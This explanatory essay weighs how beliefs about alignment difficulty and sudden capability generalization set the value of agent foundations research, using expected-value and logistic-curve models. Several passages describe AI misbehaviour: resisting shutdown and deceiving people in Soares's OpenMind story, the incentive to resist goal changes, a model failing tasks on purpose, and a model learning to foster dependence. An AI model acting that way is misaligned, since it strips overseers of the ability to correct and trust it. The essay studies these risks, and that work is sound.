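# How beliefs about alignment difficulty and sudden capability gains set the value placed on agent theory

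## What agent theory is and why its value is disputed

Agent theory, which its practitioners usually call agent foundations, is the mathematical and conceptual study of what it is to be an agent, something that has goals and beliefs and makes choices. It uses idealized models instead of working software. Most of its practitioners work in AI alignment, the field that tries to ensure that AI systems do what their makers intend. They study agents because they expect AI to become much more powerful and want it to be safe.

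Some alignment researchers consider agent theory among the most valuable work there is, while others think it nearly worthless. People on both sides know the results, so ignorance of them does not explain the disagreement. Paul Christiano, a leading advocate of aligning AI with today's machine-learning methods, wrote a 2015 paper with the agent theorists Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor on a foundation for game theory in AI. He has since said that he could see agent theory helping with the central difficulties mainly if developers gave up large-scale machine learning. He is making a judgement about how people will build AI, not disputing the theorems.

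Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on agent theory, described the wider pattern in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*. She sorts the field into "Prosers" and "Poets". Prosers tend to be optimistic, expect gradual progress in AI, and value experiments. Poets tend to be pessimistic, expect sudden jumps, and value solving problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Kosoy counts herself a Poet, so she is describing a dispute in which she takes a side. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she first offered as a typical Poet, objected that he does not expect paper solutions to work either. Kosoy also grants that almost nobody thinks either kind of research is completely worthless. Still, researchers' opinions on the pace of progress are a fair guide to their opinions of theorems about ideal agents. This needs an explanation, because no such theorem bears on whether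 AI will improve smoothly.

### Alignment and capability

Christiano set out a widely used definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its operator wants them is still aligned. Christiano chose this narrow definition because a broader one would include many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

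Other researchers use "alignment" more broadly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that produced much of the agent theory of the 2010s, has at times called an AI aligned if running it leads to good outcomes. Philosophers often divide the problem, as Dale and Saad do in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, into a normative part (which values AI systems should have) and a technical part (how to get a system to act on the values we chose). Most of the dispute over agent theory concerns the technical part. But Dawn Drescher, commenting in June 2026 on a forum thread called *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, remarked that people interested in agent theory usually mean something far more sophisticated by "alignment" than others do. If her impression is right, two researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is may be estimating the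 difficulty of different things.

A system's capabilities are what it can accomplish when it tries, such as writing software, planning, or persuading people. Its alignment concerns what it tries to accomplish. The apple-buying assistant had good alignment and poor information. A capable system with poor alignment is the worrying case, and it can be hard to recognize from outside. Kosoy gives the example of developers who train a system in an area with plenty of data and then use it in an area with little. If it does badly there, it may lack the skill or be failing on purpose. The developers see the same poor results either way, but more training data would fix only the lack of skill.

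### What agent theory studies

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, independent researcher Alex Altair compares the aim of agent theory to two older successes. Newton's *Principia* let people answer questions about the motion of bodies. The Church–Turing thesis, which holds that effective procedures can compute exactly what a simple abstract machine can, let them reason about the powers and limits of computers. Agent theorists want a mathematical account of agency that would let people answer questions about how agents may act and how to build them safely.

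Agent theorists already have an account that works for a simplified case. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces it through Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei is outside the game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller, and he can hold all of it in his head. The game is a function from button presses to results, so a good choice is easy to define as the input with the best result. Marcus Hutter's mathematical model AIXI describes an ideal player of this kind. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each program *q* a weight of 2^−ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length, so that simpler worlds count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in all computable environments. However, no computer could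 run AIXI, so it could never be part of the kind of world it reasons about.

Four problems appear once the agent is more like a real machine.

An actual AI runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, so the theory has to describe an agent that is part of what it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent *embedded*. It is smaller than its world, so it cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about that world. The usual Bayesian method, however, starts with many complete hypotheses and discards those that observations contradict.

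A real AI also has limited computing power, so it must be unsure of some things that follow from what it already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt because it assigns certainty to every logical truth. In 2016, Garrabrant, Nate Soares and three colleagues published a partial answer called logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer.

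Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets its makers modify it, or even helps them do so. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, as the altered agent would no longer pursue it.

The last problem is to define what makes a system goal-directed. Altair starts from the idea that optimization steers a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. A ball rolling down a hill and a person driving home both seem to fit that description, and a good definition should distinguish them. It should also let someone inspect a trained neural network and determine whether it contains an agent, which nobody can do reliably now.

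### An example of each kind of work

The five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant work through in detail, is a fair example of agent theory. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It is a program with access to its own source code and to that of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets *x*, and if it takes the ten it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

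Yet the agent takes the five if its search is long enough. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it, compare 5 with 0, and take the five. P is then true, because the agent does get 5, and the claim about the ten has a false condition, which makes it true in standard logic. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P (in symbols, □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that"). So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five. More search time doesn't prevent this, because the long search is how the agent finds the proof.

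Demski and Garrabrant treat the puzzle as a symptom of a more general problem. To choose, an agent has to consider what would happen if it did something else, and our standard ways of defining that fail for an agent that can predict its own behaviour. They do not expect anyone to write a future AI in formal logic, or an AI to cause a disaster by leaving money on a table.

Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with today's machine-learning methods, mostly by experimenting on existing models. Adversarial training is a typical example. If developers want a language model to refuse to help with burglaries, testers or a second model look for prompts that make it help anyway. The developers add those prompts to the training data with the desired refusals, retrain the model, and count how often it fails on new prompts. A more ambitious version includes situations in which pursuing the intended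 goal would lead to different actions than pursuing some other goal, or in which the model has reason to think nobody is monitoring it. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano is optimistic about such methods and MIRI is pessimistic.

Demski and Garrabrant compare agent theory to science and prosaic alignment research to engineering. Agent theorists mostly start from whatever confuses them, hoping that enough understanding will make the alignment problem more manageable, while prosaic researchers mostly work backwards from something a system has to do.

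The two kinds of work also differ in how researchers find out that an idea is wrong. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes spending days reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and says he has never felt that he needed an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist, creating them to study would be far too dangerous, and in his view current models do not show the phenomenon. He cites Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without laboratory results.

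In a long reply to Altair's post, a commenter objects to this position on the grounds that humans and cheap, somewhat agentic AI models already exist, and if a theory of agency doesn't explain either, we have little reason to trust it about their successors. Computation may also be unusually easy to describe mathematically. I think the objection counts more against Altair's account of his method than against his subject, because his agenda includes working out how to tell whether a machine-learning system contains an agent, and current models are an obvious place to test an answer.

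### The main participants

The best-known pessimists, MIRI's founder Yudkowsky and its president Soares, argue that current methods will not carry over to AI much smarter than people. MIRI has since changed strategy. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies which concepts very different minds would arrive at when they model the same world, and defends theory as a way to make progress. On the other side, Christiano also has a background in theory. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had earned a doctorate in learning theory, run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, and moved to the Alignment Research Center. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has written at length about when human safety would come to depend on the motives of AI systems. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, runs experiments on current language models, many of them about how to use a model safely when its motives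 may be bad. The safety teams at the large AI companies do mostly prosaic work, and Kosoy places most of their members among her Prosers.

### Four beliefs behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement between these people comes from their beliefs on four questions. The first is whether AI capabilities will at some point generalize abruptly to domains far from the training data while alignment fails to follow, which Soares named the "sharp left turn". The second is whether humanity gets only one try, because the first AI systems able to disempower us would leave no chance to correct a mistake about their motives. The third is how well findings about weaker AI systems transfer to stronger ones. The fourth is how difficult alignment is, meaning how much research, and of what kind, it will take before powerful AI reliably does what its makers intend.

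People combine these beliefs in different ways. Kosoy thinks that current AI lacks several key properties of human thought and that the missing pieces will bring spurts of progress, so her view on sudden jumps is close to Yudkowsky's. The same reasoning leads her to expect powerful AI later than Yudkowsky or Christiano does. That and her hopes for her own research make her more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Altair argues for theory mostly because he thinks humanity may get only one try with AI, whereas other sciences can build prototypes and learn from failures. He is severely concerned about extinction but does not think it is nearly certain. He also thinks one additional person would do more good by working to slow AI down than by joining him, but he stays with theory because it is what he is best at.

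## How the value of research depends on how hard the problem is

Research has value only where it changes the outcome, so people usually compare opinions of agent theory by marginal value, which is how much a little more of one kind of work changes the chance of a good outcome. This depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is, so the calculation has to cover several possible worlds and weight each by its probability.

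### A sum over possible worlds

Let V be the marginal value of some extra research. Then

V = Σ P(*w*) × G(*w*)

where *w* is a possible world, P(*w*) is its probability, and G(*w*) is the amount by which the extra research raises the chance of success if *w* is the actual world. For agent theory, G(*w*) is a product of three factors:

G(*w*) = N × F × U

N is the chance that people would succeed with the right theory and fail without it. F is how much the extra work raises the chance that someone finds the theory in time. U is the chance that the people who build powerful AI then use the theory.

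Most disputes about agent theory concern one of these factors. Christiano's remark that agent theory would help mainly if developers gave up large-scale machine learning is largely a reason to think U is low. Altair's argument that humanity may get only one try is a reason to think N is high. Someone who expects the mathematics to take a century thinks F is low.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher gives 60% probability to an easy world and 40% to a hard one. The chance that success depends on theory is 2% in the easy world and 30% in the hard one. In both, an extra project raises the chance of finding the theory in time by one percentage point, and developers would use the theory half the time. G is then 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0001 in the easy world and 0.0015 in the hard one. The expected value of G is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.0015 = 0.00066, or about 1 in 1,500, and over 90%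 of it comes from the hard world. A colleague who gives the hard world only 10% but accepts every other number gets 0.00024, a little over a third as much.

The researcher has to multiply the three factors within each world before adding the results, because the worlds that most need a theory may also be the ones where it is hardest to find. Suppose the project raises the chance of finding the theory by only 0.1 percentage points in the hard world. The correct sum is then 0.00012. Averaging each factor over both worlds and multiplying the averages gives 0.00042, which is 3.5 times the correct sum.

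### The logistic success curve

G(*w*) also depends on how close people already are to success. The probability of success, p, has to stay between 0 and 1, so it cannot keep rising in a straight line as work accumulates. Statisticians have the same problem whenever they model a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a girl of a given age has reached menarche, an example used in notes from the University of New Mexico. They usually work with the odds of success, p/(1−p), which are 1 when p is 1/2 and 2 when p is 2/3. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, and the logistic model assumes that it rises in a straight line with whatever drives the outcome.

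In the notes that driver is age. For alignment it would be useful work. If x is the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), then solving for p gives the logistic success curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^−x)

The logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^−x), where p is the chance of success, has slope e^−x/(1 + e^−x)², which equals p(1−p). The slope is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%, so the curve is about 25 times steeper in the middle than near the ends.

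A doubling of the odds, also known as one bit, adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to x wherever it starts. What it adds to the chance of success varies a great deal:

| Chance before | Odds before | Chance after one doubling | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
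| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Research adds little when alignment is already likely to succeed, because there is little failure left to prevent, or when success is very unlikely, because much else would still have to go right. When the chance of success is below a few percent, research that doubles the odds raises that chance by almost its starting value, so a person who lowers her estimate from 1% to 0.01% has to lower the value of the same work about a hundredfold.

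Yudkowsky's 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about building a very novel kind of system that has to withstand hostile pressure. He has also proposed measuring humanity's progress towards survival in log odds. The appeal is that this gives equal credit to every doubling of the odds. Ten doublings raise a chance of 0.1% to 50.6%. The first adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds almost 17 points, but the tenth adds that much only because of the nine before it. If nobody expects the later doublings to happen, the early ones are worth very little.

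The curve is an assumption about how research works, and it treats the starting chance of success as a single known number. But a pessimist may doubt her own pessimism. Suppose she is 90% sure that the chance of success is 0.01% and 10% sure that it is 50%. Doubling the odds once adds 0.01 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so the expected gain is about 1.7 points, nearly all of it from the case she considers unlikely. The value of more work therefore depends more on the spread of her beliefs than on the chance she considers most likely.

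### Problems of unknown difficulty

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered problems for which we don't know even the order of magnitude of the work needed. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture, and writing down a concrete description of human values. He counts a problem as this uncertain if, for every difficulty X, we would put no more than about 30% probability on the true difficulty lying between X and 10X.

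Cotton-Barratt assumes that solving a problem takes a threshold amount of work, D, and that anything less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D, so a person's chance of success rises smoothly with the work done. A person's true probability distribution for D is probably a broad hump on a logarithmic scale, which Cotton-Barratt replaces with a flat box. This makes D "log-uniform", meaning that every doubling of D within the box is equally likely. He admits that the box is crude, but in the example he draws it is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

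If the box runs from *a* to *b*, the chance that D is below some amount *z* is the share of the box to the left of *z*:

P(D < z) = ln(z/a)/ln(b/a)

Now suppose people have done *z* units of work and would have noticed a solution. D must be larger than *z*, so we cut off the part of the box to the left of *z* and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The chance that raising the total from *z* to z′ solves the problem is the share of what remains that lies between them:

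P(D < z′ | D > z) = [ln(z′/a) − ln(z/a)] / [ln(b/a) − ln(z/a)] = ln(z′/z)/ln(b/z)

The lower end *a* cancels out, so nobody has to estimate it.

Suppose people have spent 200 researcher-years on a theoretical problem without solving it, and funders can raise the total to 300. Assume the total needed is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 200 researcher-years and some upper limit. If the limit is a million, the chance that the extra hundred solves the problem is ln(1.5)/ln(5,000) = 0.405/8.52, or about 4.8%. If the limit is a billion, the chance is 0.405/15.42, or about 2.6%. Raising the limit a thousandfold therefore reduces the value of the extra work by a little less than half, and raising it by another factor of a thousand lowers the chance only to 1.8%. Each factor of ten has a probability of 27% under the million-year limit and 15% under the billion-year limit, so both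 distributions pass Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance.

He also considered the more extreme case of a person who has no idea of the scale of the problem. This gives D a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit, and which Fallenstein and Mennen had already proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. The chance that one more unit of work succeeds is then α/*z*, where α describes how thick the tail is. In the box it is 1/(*z* ln(*b*/*z*)). In both cases the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done, and how hard the problem might be has a weaker effect, through α or ln(*b*/*z*).

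### Two kinds of pessimism

A thousandfold fall in the odds can cut the value of work a thousandfold on the logistic curve, while a thousandfold rise in the possible difficulty roughly halves it in the box. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the first represents pessimism as lower odds and the second as greater possible difficulty.

The logistic curve can also be written as an opinion about difficulty. Suppose that doubling the total work doubles the odds of success, and that the odds reach even after a million researcher-years. After 200 researcher-years the odds are 200 in a million, and after 300 they are 300 in a million, so the extra hundred adds about 0.01 percentage points. If the odds instead reach even after a billion researcher-years, the same hundred adds 0.00001 points. A pessimist who uses the logistic curve shifts the whole hump of probability to the right,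 leaving almost none of it near the amount of work people could actually do. A pessimist who uses the box-shaped distribution moves only the right edge outwards, so she still thinks the problem might turn out to be fairly easy.

Cotton-Barratt separated these attitudes in a follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He split the tractability of a problem into three parts:

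tractability = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here *y* is some larger amount of work, p is the chance of a solution by the time people have done *y*, and θ corrects for any way in which the box misdescribes the problem. The logarithm rarely changes the answer by more than about a factor of ten, but p and θ can reduce it to nothing. If the goal is probably impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, p is tiny. In a reply to a commenter, he said that a problem with probability p of being possible is worth exactly p times what it would be worth if we were sure it was possible. If the goal is possible but certainly far off, like sending people to other stars, θ is tiny, because the present amount of work isn't inside the box.

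The claim that alignment theory "could take a billion researcher-years" should barely change how much we value it, but the claim that it will take at least a million should change this enormously. The second claim needs more evidence because it rules out every easy solution, including ones nobody has thought of. Someone could still have such evidence, and Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem with a repetitive part, where we know how much work that part takes. If any workable theory of agency required 5,000 researcher-years of routine checking, nobody could finish it with 300, however clever the central idea.

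### What a deadline changes

In ordinary science, extra research mostly makes a solution arrive sooner. A fusion reactor that arrives ten years late, for example, loses only ten years of benefits. Cotton-Barratt's overview, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014), assumes that people will probably solve any solvable problem eventually. His fusion estimate in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* uses this assumption. It assumes that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that current spending is $5 billion a year, and that the chance of success will be 50% by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. The expected return is (0.5 × 1,000)/(5 × ln 100), or about $22 for each extra dollar. If a 50% chance required ten-thousandfold growth instead, the return would still be about $11.

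Theory that would have made powerful AI safe may not help if it arrives after the AI does. Extra work then matters only if it turns failure into success by the deadline, and the chance of that depends on the total work people will have done by then. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models the chance that one more unit of work makes the difference as proportional to 1/x, where x is that total.

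In the earlier example, 200 researcher-years had been spent on the problem and the limit was a million. If the deadline were so near that other people added nothing more, another 100 researcher-years would have the 4.8% chance calculated there. If other people will bring the total to 1,000 by the deadline, the same 100 added to their work has a chance of ln(1.1)/ln(5,000), or 1.1%, of making the difference. If they will bring it to 10,000, the chance is about 0.12%. A nearer deadline lowers the overall chance of finding the theory, from 46% with 10,000 researcher-years to 19% with 1,000, but it raises the value of each additional researcher because other people will do less work before then.

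This helps people who favour theory even though they expect powerful AI soon, but it relies on the problem possibly being at the easy end of the assumed range. A deadline greatly weakens the case for theory if you believe the problem requires some minimum amount of work. If the theory needs at least 20,000 researcher-years and the field will manage 10,000, another hundred achieves nothing. An upper limit of a billion researcher-years would only halve the value of extra research, but a minimum slightly above what the field can manage removes it completely.

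Cotton-Barratt applied the 1/x rule to a choice between safety work for AI that arrives within twenty years and work for AI that arrives in the five decades after that. His colleagues' median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the late one, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these makes work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable. He then assumed instead that work today attracts more work tomorrow, so that the field's total grows exponentially, and this made the late case about one and a half times as valuable. The individual estimates varied so widely that swapping one colleague's numbers for another's could reverse the conclusion. He mainly concluded that neither case is several orders of magnitude more valuable than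 the other.

### From steam engines to P versus NP

Researchers usually describe how hard alignment is by comparing it to something people have already done or failed to do, and seldom estimate it in researcher-years. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, among them reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers). In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

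Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected safety research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenario, for reasons that fit the logistic curve. In the optimistic scenario, catastrophe is unlikely whatever researchers do. In the pessimistic one, their main contribution is evidence that safety techniques cannot work, which could persuade governments and other institutions to stop development. The company also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It saw a place for conceptual work but expected research grounded in experiments to matter most, because without experiments it is easy to focus on problems that never arise and miss ones that do.

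Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, later drew a graph that alignment researchers now use as a common scale for how hard alignment is. It has five levels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians have worked on it for over fifty years.

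Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the graph in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models fairly well aligned. If alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he puts it at the trivial or steam engine level and expects developers to succeed. But he thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible and that there is little evidence against it so far. He somewhat doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could be close.

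His reason is that developers have mostly not yet met the hard parts. People can still check what current models do, and the misbehaviour researchers have found is easy to recognize. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training AI on long tasks that reward gaining resources and influence. He still considers this the most worrying route because developers have done little such training. As evidence has come in, he has lowered his estimate for a different route, in which a model becomes misaligned just from learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

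Readers of Hubinger's essay disagreed widely about how hard the problem is. One commenter thought alignment was on track, largely because of the work at Anthropic, and suggested that people elsewhere find something else to do. That advice would make sense at the top of the logistic curve. Hubinger had remarked that the values of Claude 3 Opus, suitably extrapolated, might compare well with a typical person's, and another commenter objected that the model had covered no more than a millionth of that distance. If we read this as a claim about how much of the work is done, success requires at least a million times the work so far, and increasing the work by half has no chance of success. If a million times the work so far were instead the upper limit of the box, the same increase would have a 2.9% chance.

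*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a forum post, puts numbers on the scale. It estimates that steam engine safety took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, that the Apollo programme and the rocketry that led up to it took about 3.5 million, and that alignment has taken between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The writer compared how far each effort had got at a similar stage, judged alignment to be harder than steam engines and probably easier than Apollo, and guessed that the work is 10–20% done. These figures are weak evidence because they came from chatbots that disagreed with each other. One estimate of alignment work so far ran from 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and another from 12,000 to 26,000.

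Such errors have little effect on the box model's results. If the upper limit is Apollo's 3.5 million person-years and alignment has received 10,000 so far, doubling the work has a chance of ln 2/ln 350, or about 12%, of solving alignment. With 3,600 person-years so far the chance is 10%, and with 27,000 it is 14%.

The difficulty of P versus NP can't be measured well by effort. By the same writer's estimate, mathematicians have given it only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, far less than Apollo took. The problem needs a new idea that few people are able to look for, so money and staff help much less. The writer thinks that people who believe alignment is this hard usually also believe that most current safety work will not help with superintelligent AI, and that success depends on some abstract advance, possibly in agent foundations. The writer doubts this, because safety in most fields comes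 from many layers of precautions and patient repairs.

The scale also leaves out how many attempts people get. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), by another forum writer, disputes Hubinger's confidence about the easier levels. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and is said to have crashed it into a wall. Later builders could add brakes, but a comparable oversight in a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. Some commenters replied that Olah's scale measures total effort, however people spend it. Others replied that a problem with only one attempt belongs higher on the scale. A researcher who uses the first reading has to account for the number of attempts separately, or her estimate of N will be too low.

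N and F differ at each level of the scale. At the steam engine level, theory mattered but came late and took little work. Savery patented his steam pump in 1698, thermodynamics developed mostly between 1820 and 1880, and by the forum writer's estimates it made up only a few percent of the total work on safety. In rocketry the theory came first. The rocket equation dates from 1903, and the pioneers of the next four decades put in a few hundred person-years, compared with more than three million for Apollo. At the P versus NP level, N is close to 1 because nothing works without the missing idea, but F is low because another researcher adds little to the chance of finding it before a deadline. If the problem is impossible, F is zero. N tends to rise with difficulty while F falls, so N × F is largest somewhere between the easy levels and the impossible one. If alignment turns out to be an Apollo-sized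 problem that needs its own equivalent of the rocket equation, a few hundred researcher-years of theory could be worth far more than their share of the effort.

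## Sharp capability generalization: the claim and the evidence for it

Soares thinks that methods for aligning AI will stop carrying over from one system to the next just when people most need them to. He set out this idea, called the sharp left turn, in his 2022 post *A central AI alignment problem*.

He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose skills generalize far beyond its training data. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. It would not need training for its most dangerous feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. At the same time, the good behaviour its makers had trained into it would turn out to be shallow and fail to generalize with its skills.

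Soares illustrates this with a fictional company called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue goals that the staff describe in English. The staff also train them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, so the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then one system starts to generalize. The training that taught it to think accurately, for example by correcting a habit of assuming that bad situations are unlikely, still works, but the training to accept shutdown does not. The system starts avoiding shutdown and deceiving people when that is useful.

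Soares does not consider alignment extraordinarily hard as a technical problem. He compares it to mastering any other scientific field, which people have done many times. He is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody works on the part of the problem that the left turn would expose.

### What the claim is not

A sharp left turn is different from a fast takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and alignment could in principle survive a fast one. A left turn could also take a while. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025), a review of the debate, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a left turn but would bet on something more gradual than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. The claim also doesn't depend on an AI rewriting its own code. Soares points out that humans have far outstripped the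 other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

A jump in a benchmark score is weak evidence for a sharp left turn. A model can improve suddenly on a mathematics test because its developers trained it on more mathematics, whereas a sharp left turn would involve gains in domains it wasn't trained for. Skill benchmarks also can't show whether alignment has failed.

Deception is a separate danger from a sharp left turn. An AI may start deceiving people after the turn without having hidden anything before it. In the same way, people who lived 100,000 years ago had no secret plan to invent contraception. They liked sex, and their descendants found new ways to have it without having children. Even a perfect test for hidden goals would therefore miss a goal that the system has not yet formed.

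### Three claims in one

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind split the scenario into three claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022).

The first claim is that capabilities will generalize far, so that some AI will perform impressively in many new domains without anyone optimizing it for them. The scenario in which AI disempowers humanity depends on this claim because no developer will directly train an AI to do that. The second claim is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition, because the system gains its new abilities in a new way or reaches a qualitatively higher level. The third is that humans cannot intervene, because they either don't notice the problem in time or notice it but can't fix it fast enough.

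Capabilities in different domains might all generalize at once, and they might do so in an abrupt jump instead of continuously. Both claims make the scenario more dangerous, but neither is essential to it, so people can reject the "sharp" part and accept the rest.

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest ways that capabilities could generalize far. In general, the system would start learning and reasoning outside the training process, as human culture develops outside genetic evolution and moves faster. An AI might write notes to itself and learn from them. It might gain lasting memory and accumulate knowledge until it reaches a critical point, so that alignment methods appear to work before that point and fail after it. Or it might come across an explanation of how to reason step by step, and then do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth.

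An abrupt jump would need a capability overhang, in which many skills improve smoothly but one missing skill holds them all back until the system acquires it. That skill could be situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what the system is and how people train and use it. A system with this understanding could use it in planning and so get more out of the abilities it already had.

In a later review of the post, one of its writers compared the left turn with a broader account of AI risk that several researchers roughly agree on. That account includes far generalization and the failure to intervene, but not the claims that generalization is simultaneous or abrupt, or that existing alignment techniques become fundamentally inadequate. It probably needs only a weaker claim about those techniques, such as that tools for inspecting a network miss some deceptive reasoning.

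A person's probability for the whole scenario is a product:

P(left turn) = P(far generalization) × P(alignment fails, given far generalization) × P(humans fail to intervene, given both)

Suppose one researcher assigns these probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 20%. Another agrees on the first and last but gives alignment only a 10% chance of failing, which lowers the product to 4%. In this invented example, the two agree that AI will become extremely capable but differ fivefold on the probability of the world in which theory might matter most. Most of the argument over the left turn is about the middle factor, the probability that alignment fails.

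### Why skills might generalize and goals might not

Soares compares general competence to a well that a learning system slides into. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully because a simple logical structure lies behind them, just as the same laws of arithmetic apply whenever someone counts apples. But this structure doesn't determine what the system uses its competence for, and no comparable slope leads it towards the goals its makers want.

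Yudkowsky attributes the asymmetry to feedback in a passage from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that Byrnes quotes. He argues that a false belief makes a system's predictions fail, so training corrects it, but a goal that fits its makers' wishes in every test and departs from them elsewhere causes no failed predictions, so nothing corrects it.

An AI may also become less corrigible as it becomes more capable, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Soares expects a trained habit of accepting shutdown to disappear the way arithmetic errors do when people learn arithmetic properly.

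*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay by a writer at the AI company Goodfire, develops this side of the argument. It points out that a training environment is almost never quite what its designers think it is. The data contain errors, and the system finds strategies that nobody considered. Skills can still improve under these conditions. If developers mean to teach a model weather records but load Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model will recite the weather poorly but will still know more than before.

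Errors do more harm when the target is a particular set of values. The essay describes an AI with something like human empathy that has to work through ten million calculus problems and might spend some of its time wondering whether this is the best thing it could be doing. An AI that cares only about finishing the problems would score slightly better, so training would favour it. If this is right, developers may be selecting against the values they want even on the training data.

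The same essay argues that a capable system repairs its skills but not its values. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it uses the rule to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the result won't make sense, and the model can trace the error and drop the rule. Now suppose flaws in training have taught a model to value seeming nice and making people depend on it, when the developers wanted it to value being nice. The model may notice that it wants people to depend on it, but this desire doesn't make any calculation come out wrong. Whether the model tries to change the desire depends on its other desires.

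The writer considers the reply that a model might want to have whatever values its trainers intended, and would then correct itself. The writer answers that someone first has to instil that wish, cleanly enough that it dominates the model's decisions. How cleanly is a crux that the argument from feedback doesn't settle. That argument shows that the world corrects mistakes about facts but not mistakes about values, which leaves open how large the mistakes about values will be and how long people will remain able to correct them.

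### The evolution analogy and Pope's objection

Soares relies on human evolution as the one known example of general intelligence developing. Natural selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly measures how well an individual spreads its genes, including through relatives. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Their human descendants can, but they still do not eat and mate for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to remove their enjoyment of food. Meanwhile, their capabilities shot past those of every other species, even on old measures such as flying speed and carrying capacity.

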